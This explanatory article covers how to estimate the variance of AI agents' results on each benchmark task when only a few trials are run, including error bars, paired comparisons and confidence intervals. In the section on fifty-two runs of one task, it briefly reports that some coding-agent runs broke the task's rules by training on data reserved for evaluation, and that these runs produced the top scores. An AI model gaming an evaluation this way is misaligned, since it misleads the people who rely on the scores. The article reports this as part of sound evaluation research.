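# Estimating how much an AI system's results vary on each task when trials are few

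## What varies when the same task is run again

Developers and outside testers measure an AI system by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the answers. A task is one problem with a fixed way of scoring, such as repairing a software fault so that certain tests pass. Each attempt at a task is a trial. The terms "task" and "trial" follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks that people use to compare systems. Many of the systems now being tested are agents, which work through a task in many steps, calling software tools and responding to the results.

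An agent may pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next. Each task i has a success probability, p_i, which is the share of trials that a fixed system would pass in the long run. Evaluators never observe p_i, only the pass rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of trials, m. When m is between one and ten, the pass rate can be far from p_i.

In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, one model scored zero on one run of a task and 0.679 of the available points on another, although the testers reset the software to an identical state each time. Which of two models appears better can also depend on the run. On an expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and a Gemini model 0.10 on the first run, but Qwen scored 0.10 and Gemini 0.70 on the third.

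### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and found that results varied even at temperature zero, which should remove chance altogether. They point to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests together.

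Long tasks magnify small differences because each step of an agent's work depends on all the steps before it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different solution strategies. They also found that the pass rate on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

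The computing environment can also vary between runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running a benchmark of command-line tasks under strict memory limits, where a momentary spike in memory use could kill the agent's workspace. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under the strict limits and 0.5% with no limit. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though they did not measure this formally.

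Scoring also adds variation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list ambiguous task wording and approximate answer matching among the causes of trial-to-trial variation. In their own experiments, they allowed 120 seconds per question and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow server could lower an agent's score.

A success probability therefore applies to the whole combination of model, tools, environment and scorer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines it for a fixed agent configuration and grader. A memory spike that occurs in only some trials adds to the variation between trials, while a memory limit that applies to every trial changes p_i itself. In Anthropic's experiment, removing the limit raised the success rate by 6 points.

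### Why trials are few

Agent trials cost money because every step takes at least one call to the model, and a task can run for dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the measured price of one trial of every task in a benchmark for three leading models as of June 2026. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, cost between $715 and $935. SWE-bench Multimodal, with 517 tasks, cost up to $2,270. At those prices, ten trials per task on SWE-bench Verified would cost between $7,150 and $9,350 for one version of one agent, and a development team may want a new measurement after every change.

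Most researchers run each task once, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. Even well-funded studies limit the number of trials. Mustahsan and colleagues ran 64 trials per question for most systems but only 8 for an expensive research agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs for each pairing in its comparison of coding agents, but all on a single task. This gives a good picture of that task and very little information about any other.

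### Two variances and the identity that links them

If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean score over many trials of task i is the success probability, p_i. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which equals the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean score. Squaring doesn't change 0 or 1, so the mean of the squared scores is also p_i, and the variance is p_i − p_i², or p_i(1 − p_i). This within-task variance is highest, at 0.25, when the system passes the task half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and to zero when the system always passes or always fails. The success probability therefore determines the variance for pass/fail tasks, but with partial credit, two tasks with the same average score can have very different spreads.

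The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) it would have across repeats of the whole evaluation. For one task's pass rate over m independent trials, it is the square root of p_i(1 − p_i)/m. At p_i = 0.5, that is 25 percentage points with four trials and 5 points with 100.

The formula requires p_i, which the evaluator is trying to estimate, so evaluators usually substitute the observed pass rate. If every trial passed, the estimated standard error is zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish that the true probability is one. For example, a system with a 0.9 probability of success on a task will pass three out of three trials about 73% of the time.

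Tasks also differ from one another. The between-task variance, τ² (tau squared), is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks. It measures how unequal the tasks are in difficulty for this particular system, and it would be there even if evaluators knew every p_i exactly. With mean(p) for the average success probability over all N tasks, the two variances obey an identity:

mean(p) × (1 − mean(p)) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + τ²

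The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is mean(p) minus the average of p_i². The average of p_i² is mean(p)² + τ², by the definition of variance. Substituting the second into the first and moving τ² across gives average of p_i(1 − p_i) + τ² = mean(p)(1 − mean(p)).

Suppose the system has a success probability of 0.1 on half the tasks and 0.9 on the other half. The overall success rate is 0.5, so the left side of the identity is 0.25. Within-task variance is 0.09 on every task, and each success probability is 0.4 away from the mean, so τ² is 0.16. The two sides match, since 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Using 0.25 as the within-task variance would overstate it by a factor of nearly three.

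Many other mixes of tasks have the same overall rate:

| Success probabilities across tasks | Average within-task variance | Between-task variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The system in the top row has a 0.5 probability of passing each task, while the one in the bottom row gets the same result every time it repeats a task. The overall pass rate cannot distinguish the two. It only gives an upper limit on the average within-task variance, mean(p)(1 − mean(p)), which is reached only when the success probability p is the same for every task.

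*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the even spread in the second row as a worked example of why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. In the example, a model gives one-token answers to a true/false test. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so every success probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. This moves the test from the second row to the bottom one, which removes the variation between trials but triples the variance between tasks.

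Real benchmarks show the same trade-off between the two parts. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether a logical argument is valid. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each set. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their results differed more from one table question to another.

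### The tasks at hand, or the tasks they stand for

How much either variance matters depends on what the score is supposed to measure. An evaluator may want the system's true average on these N tasks only, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or its average over the wider population of similar tasks from which these came, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, describes that population as a "question universe". This population is usually hypothetical, since few benchmark builders draw their tasks at random from a larger set.

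For the fixed tasks, the only uncertainty comes from the limited number of trials, and the variance of the overall score is the average within-task variance divided by N × m. More trials can make this variance as small as desired. For the population of tasks, the variance has a further term, τ²/N, which more trials don't reduce. Running the same 100 tasks a thousand times each would measure performance on those tasks almost exactly but give no information about tasks that weren't included. Milletarì and Kundu add that extra trials can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

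Here is the half-and-half example again, with 100 tasks and independent trials. (Independence is an assumption, and the time-of-day drift at Anthropic is one reason to be careful with it.)

| Trials per task | Standard error, these 100 tasks | Standard error, task population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 4.0 points |

Two systems can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that one is better in general stays weak.

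A common shortcut treats all N × m results as independent trials and takes the square root of mean(p)(1 − mean(p))/(N × m) as the standard error. With four trials per task in this example, that gives 2.5 points, which is too large for the fixed tasks and much too small for the population. Mustahsan and colleagues give this formula for their confidence intervals, but a few pages later they give the correct population variance, which has two separate terms. The mistake is easy to make because the two formulas agree when there is one trial per task. Milletarì and Kundu measured the error in a simulation with 20 tasks, 20 trials of each, and success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The standard error was 7.3 points when they kept the tasks separate and 2.5 points when they pooled the trials.

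### What the variance is for

Most people who ask about within-task variance want an error bar on a benchmark score. This is the least demanding use because, when the set of tasks is fixed, it requires only the average of the within-task variances. Overestimates on some tasks and underestimates on others can therefore largely cancel.

This does not help with a statement about one task. A company about to let an agent handle refunds wants to know how reliably it handles refunds. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The overall pass rate is a poor estimate of reliability on a single task. In the half-and-half example it is 0.5, which would imply a 12.5% chance of three straight successes, but the real chance is 73% on the good tasks and 0.1% on the bad ones.

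An evaluator who can run more trials may also want to compare tasks to decide where to run them. If two tasks have had the same number of trials, one more trial on a task with a success probability of 0.5 reduces the variance of the fixed-benchmark score about 25 times as much as one more on a task at 0.99. But the evaluator has to identify the more variable tasks from the few trials already run, which give only rough estimates of each task's success probability.

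There are four main approaches to estimating within-task variance from so few trials. One is to average across tasks, which gives only a single, fairly precise estimate of the typical variance. Another is to use each task's own trials alone and accept that there will often be too few to give an answer. A third is to move each task's noisy pass rate part of the way toward what is usual for the other tasks in the evaluation, which statisticians call shrinkage, and calculate the variance from the adjusted rate. The last is to move each task's variance estimate toward the value predicted by a curve fitted across tasks, based on a known feature such as task length.

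## The case for averaging across tasks

An evaluator who only wants an error bar on a benchmark score does not need a reliable variance estimate for any single task, because errors in the per-task estimates largely cancel when averaged. On this view, having too few trials is a smaller problem than having too few tasks.

### One score per task

Miller set out the usual method in 2024. The evaluator averages the m trials of each task, which leaves one number per task, and then measures how much those N numbers differ:

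standard error = √(s²/N)

Here s² is the sample variance of the task averages, which is the sum of their squared distances from the overall mean, divided by N − 1. According to Anthropic, the open-source evaluation framework Inspect computes standard errors this way through its "epochs" setting, which repeats each task.

The formula has no separate term for the spread of trials within a task because it already includes that noise, and adding a term would count it twice. A task's average can be far from the overall mean because the task is unusually easy or hard, or because its few trials happened to go well or badly. If trials are independent, the expected variance of the task averages is τ² plus the average within-task variance divided by m. Dividing this sum by N gives the variance of the overall score for the population of tasks.

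The same sum shows how much extra trials help. For success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller calculates that running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the overall score by a third. Four trials per task cut it by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises adding trials until the average within-task variance divided by m is much smaller than τ², because further trials then reduce the overall variance very little.

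The method also works for partial credit. Miller notes that the report on the Llama 3 models used the pass/fail formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

### When tasks are related

Miller's basic formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage of text. A system that misreads the passage will probably get several of the questions wrong, so ten such questions give less information than ten unrelated ones.

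For these benchmarks, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. For every pair of tasks in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two tasks' deviations from the overall mean. The evaluator then divides the sum of these products by N² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the two differed by only about 10%.

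Repeated trials of one task are also a group of related results, so the clustered formula can be applied to all N × m trials with each task as a group. This gives the same variance as averaging each task's trials first, apart from a factor of N/(N − 1).

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much grouping can matter. Qiu scored a small language model on repeated draws of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many school mathematics problems from each of its templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as in the first, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

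Some groupings have a smaller effect. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories, but for a typical system the repository explained only 3.4% of the variance in results. Qiu also found that a method that resamples whole groups, similar in purpose to Miller's correction, fails when there are few groups. Its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. A single repository can't show how much repositories differ, so Qiu estimates the correlation within groups from earlier results on other data and uses that to widen the error bar. For overall pass rates, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

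### Isolating the within-task part

If the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, Miller's standard error is too large because it includes τ². The evaluator then needs the average within-task variance by itself, and estimating it requires at least two trials per task.

For a single task with observed pass rate r over m trials, the usual estimate of the variance is r(1 − r) × m/(m − 1). On its own, r(1 − r) is too small on average, because the trial results are closer to their own average than to the true success probability. The factor m/(m − 1) makes the estimate unbiased, so its average over many repeats of the evaluation would equal the true variance.

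With two trials, the variance estimate for a task is 0 if they agree and 0.5 if they disagree. This is a very poor estimate for any single task, since 0.5 is twice the largest variance a pass/fail task can have. But it is right on average for every task. If the system passes task i with probability p_i, two independent trials disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), because either trial can be the one that passes. Multiplying by 0.5 gives p_i(1 − p_i), which is the task's true variance. The mean of all N estimates is therefore also right on average for the mean variance across tasks, even if the tasks differ in difficulty and variance.

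Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tasks twice each. Both trials pass on 80 tasks, both fail on 80, and the trials disagree on 40. The estimated average within-task variance is half of 40/200, or 0.10. Across repeats of the evaluation, the number of disagreements would have a standard deviation of at most about 5.7, so the variance estimate is uncertain by about 14%. The standard error of the average score on these 200 tasks is the square root of 0.10/400, or 1.6 points. Taking the square root roughly halves the relative uncertainty, so the standard error is uncertain by only about 7%, or a tenth of a point.

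Miller's method gives a different number from the same data. The task averages are 1 for 80 tasks, 0 for 80 and 0.5 for 40, so their variance is 0.20 and the standard error for the population is 3.2 points. Subtracting the trial noise, 0.10/2, from this variance gives an estimated τ² of 0.15.

| Calculation from the same 400 trials | Standard error | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average within-task variance, divided by 400 | 1.6 points | These 200 tasks |
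| Variance of the task averages, divided by 200 | 3.2 points | The population of tasks |
| All 400 trials treated as separate tasks | 2.5 points | Neither |

Some evaluators measure the noise more directly by running the whole benchmark several times and taking the variance of the overall scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared this with averaging the per-task variances in a simulation of 100 questions with five trials each. Both methods use the same trials and estimate the same quantity, but the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-task estimate. The simulation somewhat favors the per-task method, because every question had a success probability of 0.5, where that method does best. If the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio would still be about 33.

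The per-task method requires the trials of different tasks to be independent within a run. If a slow server lowers every score in one run, the shared drop will show up in the overall scores but not in the average of the per-task variances.

Wang also shows that dividing by m instead of m − 1 makes every task's variance estimate too small, and averaging over more tasks doesn't remove this shared error. With two trials, the average would be half what it should be. The correction matters most when an evaluator compares two similar models, because the real differences between tasks are then small and easy to confuse with trial noise. In a test on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang used five trials per problem to estimate the between-task variance of the difference between two models. Without the correction, the estimate had a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems.

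### Counting trials as tasks

The mistake in the last row of the table is much worse when there are few tasks and many trials. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials per task, pooling the trials gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3. The within-task part alone was 2.0 points, so nearly all of the correct standard error came from having only 20 tasks.

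They then repeated the calculation on the same simulated data with 2 to 100 trials per task. The pooled standard error kept shrinking as they added trials, because the formula counts each trial as a new task. At 100 trials per task it would be about 1.1 points. The correct standard error levelled off, since there were still only 20 tasks.

### Comparing two systems

Evaluators often care more about whether one system beats another than about a single score. If both systems attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which computes the standard error from the N per-task differences between their averages. When the same tasks are hard for both systems, taking differences removes much of the variation in difficulty. In Miller's example, where the systems' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no trial noise, pairing reduces the variance by a third.

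Pairing doesn't reduce trial noise, because luck on one system's trial is unrelated to luck on the other's. Trial noise therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining noise. Wang measured within-task noise ("prediction noise") and between-task noise ("data noise") for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger.

Wang's figures below illustrate this for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. "Averaged" means that the evaluator has run enough trials to remove most of the prediction noise.

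| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work much better together because they remove different parts of the noise. On MATH500, data noise typically contributed less than half as much standard error as prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, two versions of a model that started training from the same point had data noise about a sixth of their prediction noise. When Wang averaged results over five consecutive checkpoints of each version, the difference between the two versions rose from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

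Extra trials therefore help more when comparing similar systems than Miller's calculation for a single system suggests. But the pattern depends on settings. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang used only tests that score answers for correctness and did not adjust for related questions.

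### How many runs are enough

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the largest set of repeated agent trials discussed so far. They ran 500 tasks ten times with each of twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, for 60,000 trials in all. The standard deviation of the overall score across runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, depending on the combination. For example, the coding model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, but its runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

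They used these figures to calculate how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a real difference between two agents:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation across runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. At the observed median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. For the 1-point difference, the number of runs per agent falls to 8 if σ is 0.7 and rises to 51 if σ is 1.8.

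These numbers are rough because each σ comes from only ten overall scores. That makes σ uncertain by about a quarter, and the required number of runs depends on σ², which is uncertain by about half. Wang warns that this way of measuring noise is less efficient. Averaging the variances of the 500 tasks would give a steadier estimate of σ from the same trials, if the tasks in a run are independent.

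The calculation also holds the benchmark fixed, so its result applies only to these 500 tasks. Wang thinks this is the wrong target for most evaluations, because people usually want to measure an underlying ability. He makes exceptions for cases where the particular questions matter, such as a driving test with a published list of questions or an important unsolved problem.

Miller's version of the calculation is for the population of tasks, so it includes the between-task variance of the difference. In one of his examples, with 198 tasks, going from one trial per task to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited trials would reduce it only to about 6.6. In another example, with no trial noise, detecting a 3-point difference still takes 969 tasks.

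### Where averaging stops helping

A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with one answer each, and checked how often the interval contained the true success rate. At 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Smaller benchmarks did worse, and the clustered and paired versions of the interval also failed when there were few questions.

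An interval based on the estimated standard error fails most clearly when a system passes every task, because the estimate is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from about 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely gives nearly the same range.

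Both of these simple intervals require a count of independent results, so neither can be applied directly to repeated trials. Entering 400 trials of 200 tasks would repeat the mistake of counting trials as tasks. For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall one. The same structure would fit trials grouped by task. This model was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every size. It had an advantage because they had generated the data from it, but in further tests where its assumptions didn't match the data, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

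Researchers disagree about how many tasks a benchmark needs. Wang treats anything above 100 questions as enough for the central limit theorem, while Bowyer and colleagues warn against relying on it with "fewer than a few hundred" and set no hard cut-off. The estimate of within-task variance can also be poor on a large benchmark if results vary on only a few tasks. If the trials had disagreed on only 4 of the 200 tasks, the estimate would be uncertain by about 50%.

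With one trial per task, an evaluator cannot estimate within-task variance. Miller's standard error for the population of tasks still works, because the spread of single results includes both within-task and between-task variance. For the fixed set of tasks, the evaluator has only the upper limit on within-task variance set by the overall pass rate. Public results for SWE-bench Verified contain one answer per task, so Wang could measure only the total noise there.

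Averages also hide what happens on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 banking-support tasks before and after additional training. Its average pass rate rose by 14.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2, but its observed pass rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops are probably noise, and the average, though precise, doesn't show which.

The example with 200 tasks has the same problem. Its results would be typical of a system with a success probability of about 0.89 on half the tasks and 0.11 on the other half, but also of a system that always passes 60 tasks, always fails 60 and has a 50% chance on the remaining 80. Both systems would average about 80 double passes, 80 double failures and 40 disagreements, so the error bars are the same too. But among the tasks passed twice, almost all of the first system's would have a success probability of about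 0.89, while about a quarter of the second system's would have a probability of only 0.5.

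## The case for judging each task by its own trials

A company about to let an agent handle refunds can look at only the refund trials, without assuming that refunds resemble any other task in the benchmark.

Judging each task by its own trials also keeps other tasks' results from shifting the estimates for unusual tasks. Suppose an agent passes most tasks about 90% of the time but fails one task in all ten trials. A method that also uses results from other tasks will raise the estimate for this one, because success probabilities near zero are rare in the benchmark. The ten trials alone give an estimate of zero, with a 95% interval from 0% to 31%, which is enough to show that the task is different. Evaluators often run repeated trials to find such tasks.

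Anyone with the list of passes and failures can also check the result simply by redoing the calculation. Adding 50 easy tasks to the benchmark doesn't change the result.

Variation is often concentrated in a few tasks, which makes an average across tasks misleading. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes five runs of the same agent on each of 50 tasks. The agent earned full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six. On each of the other two, it earned full credit in four of the five runs, for an estimated variance of 0.2. The average variance across all 50 tasks is 0.008, although the estimate is zero for 48 of them.

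### What a few passes and failures can show

The unbiased variance estimate, r(1 − r) × m/(m − 1), extends the two-trial method to every pair of trials and equals half the share of pairs that disagree. If c of the m trials pass, each pass disagrees with each of the m − c failures. That makes c(m − c) disagreements among m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and half of that share is

c(m − c) / (m(m − 1)) = r(1 − r) × m/(m − 1)

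since r is c/m.

With three trials, the variance estimate can only be 0 or 1/3. If the success probability is 0.9, the true variance is 0.09. The estimate is 0 when all three trials agree, which happens 73% of the time, and 1/3 otherwise. The estimates average 0.09, but neither possible value is close to that.

| Trials | Possible variance estimates | Chance of a zero estimate if p = 0.9 | Chance of a zero estimate if p = 0.5 |
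|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0.50 | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 0, 0.33 | 73% | 25% |
| 5 | 0, 0.20, 0.30 | 59% | 6% |
| 10 | 0, 0.10, 0.18, 0.23, 0.27, 0.28 | 35% | 0.2% |

A few trials are therefore much better at showing that a task varies than at showing that it doesn't. One pass and one failure prove that both can happen, at least if the scorer and environment worked properly, but five passes on a task are only weak evidence that it always passes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes running each task five times and calling it "varied" if the score moves from one band to another and "stable" otherwise. This rule would label a pass/fail task with a success probability of 0.9 "stable" 59% of the time. The scheme also discards runs that failed for infrastructure reasons, such as a dead workspace, which can leave fewer than five.

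*AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, includes five runs on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. Its results vary on the 16 mixed cases, and probably also on some of the 15 it always passed. If the agent had a 0.9 probability of passing a case, an evaluator would need 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

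### Intervals for the success probability

An interval for the success probability shows how much the trials leave open. The usual plug-in interval puts the observed pass rate into the standard error formula:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m)

As with a perfect benchmark score, this interval has no width when all the trials agree, which is what usually happens when a reliable agent has few trials. With three trials and a true probability of 0.9, the interval is 100% to 100% after three passes, 13% to 120% after two, and −20% to 87% after one. This "95%" interval therefore contains the true value only after exactly two passes, which happens 24% of the time.

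The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results at random, has the same flaw, since resampling three passes can only produce more passes. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using them for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

One of several better intervals is the exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson. It excludes any success probability that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or one at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. If the success probability is p, the chance of three passes out of three is p³, which equals 0.025 when p is 0.29, so the exact interval runs from 29% to 100%.

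The Wilson interval works for a single task's trials as well as for a small benchmark. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which applies the interval to the rate at which agents leak private information, gives the full formula. With z = 1.96, it is

(r + z²/2m ± z × √(r(1 − r)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

If all m trials pass, the lower limit simplifies to m/(m + z²), which is 44% for three trials. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals, because many of its groups of results are small and have rates near zero.

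A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how likely each success probability is before any trials. A uniform prior treats them all as equally likely, and after c passes in m trials, the updated distribution is Beta(c + 1, m − c + 1). After three passes out of three, the probability that p is below any value x is x⁴, so the middle 95% runs from 40% to 99.4%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) advocates similar Bayesian estimates for ranking models. The uniform prior uses no results from other tasks, whereas a prior learned from those results would be a form of borrowing.

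| Result | Plug-in | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 pass | 13–120% | 9–99% | 21–94% | 19–93% |
| 3 of 3 pass | 100–100% | 29–100% | 44–100% | 40–99.4% |
| 5 of 5 pass | 100–100% | 48–100% | 57–100% | 54–99.6% |
| 10 of 10 pass | 100–100% | 69–100% | 72–100% | 72–99.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. But they drew the true success rates in their test uniformly between 0 and 1, so their results are averages over easy and hard tasks. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals can do worse at a particular rate. With three trials and a true success rate of 0.95, they contain the true rate only 86% of the time, because both exclude it whenever a trial fails. The exact interval contains it more than 99% of the time, and is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least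 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. That guarantee is worth the extra width when someone has to decide whether an agent is reliable enough for one important task.

None of these intervals narrows down the variance much after a few passes. The exact intervals for three out of three and five out of five both include a success probability of 0.5, so they allow every possible variance from 0 to 0.25. Ten passes out of ten still allow a variance of up to 0.21. It takes 36 passes in a row to put the whole exact interval above 0.9, which keeps the variance below 0.09. For the refund company, three passes out of three are consistent with a chance of anywhere from 2.5% to 100% that the next three trials all pass.

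Estimating the chance of several successes in a row introduces another error. If four of five trials pass, cubing the pass rate gives a 51% chance of three straight passes. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates the chance on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all groups of three trials that contain only passes, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* uses the simpler method.

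### Scores with partial credit

Many tasks give a score on a continuous scale. Here s² stands for the sample variance of one task's m scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with true variance σ², then (m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has a mean of m − 1 and a variance of 2(m − 1). Dividing by m − 1 shows that s² is right on average, with a relative error of

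√(2/(m − 1))

With three trials, this is 100%, so the typical error is as large as the variance itself. The same distribution gives an interval for the true standard deviation:

| Trials | Relative error of the variance estimate | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.69 to 1.8 |
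| 52 | 20% | 0.84 to 1.2 |

With three trials, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about twelve times the lower limit. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research tasks, reports the standard deviation of three runs only as a description of those runs and gives no confidence interval. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics at all for fewer than 15 items. A similar cutoff for trials would rule out nearly every judgment about a single task. A wide interval is more useful than no interval, as long as readers are shown how wide it is.

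The normal distribution often describes agent scores poorly. A run may fail completely and score zero, or get most of the way and score between 0.6 and 0.8. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore separates the rate at which runs clear a basic hurdle from the variation in scores among those that do. This shows whether an agent is unreliable at getting started or uneven in the quality of its work. But selecting runs by their outcome can bias the variance estimate, so the paper reports the variation both with and without the runs that failed to clear the hurdle. The split also shrinks an already small sample, so if two of five runs score zero, only three are left to estimate the variation in quality.

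### Fifty-two runs of one task

With enough trials, we can estimate how much results vary on a task from that task alone. *Identical Runs, Different Results* shows how many trials this can take. In its main experiment, three coding agents were each tested with two language models, and each of the six pairings attempted the same task 52 times. The agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agents hadn't seen.

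The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107. The average scores of the six pairings were all within 0.0095 of one another, so two runs of one pairing could easily differ by more than the averages of any two pairings did. Scoring error was about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in what the agents produced.

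Comparisons based on three runs were unreliable. When the researchers drew three runs from each of two pairings that used the same model, the pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that distinguishing two agents using the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Those numbers are somewhat low because the researchers picked the largest differences after seeing the results.

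The standard deviations of the six pairings ranged from 0.0096 to 0.0125. With about 50 runs each, sampling error alone should make such estimates vary by about 10%, which is how much these six varied. So even this experiment gives no real evidence that some pairings are more consistent than others, because comparing two variances takes far more runs than estimating one.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten produced the seven highest scores. Including them raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. An evaluator who ran the task only three times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no rule-breaking, and might then underestimate how much the scores vary.

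The variance also depends on how the task is scored. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the typical standard deviation fell to 0.0060. The results apply to one task with one scoring rule, so they can't show whether other coding tasks vary as much.

Running one task this many times can be affordable. At list prices, excluding the models' reasoning text, 52 runs cost between $23 and $70 for each of the six pairings. With a larger model, which the researchers tested separately, the range was about $450 to $555. Doing the same for hundreds of tasks would cost much more.

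### Testing a hundred tasks at once

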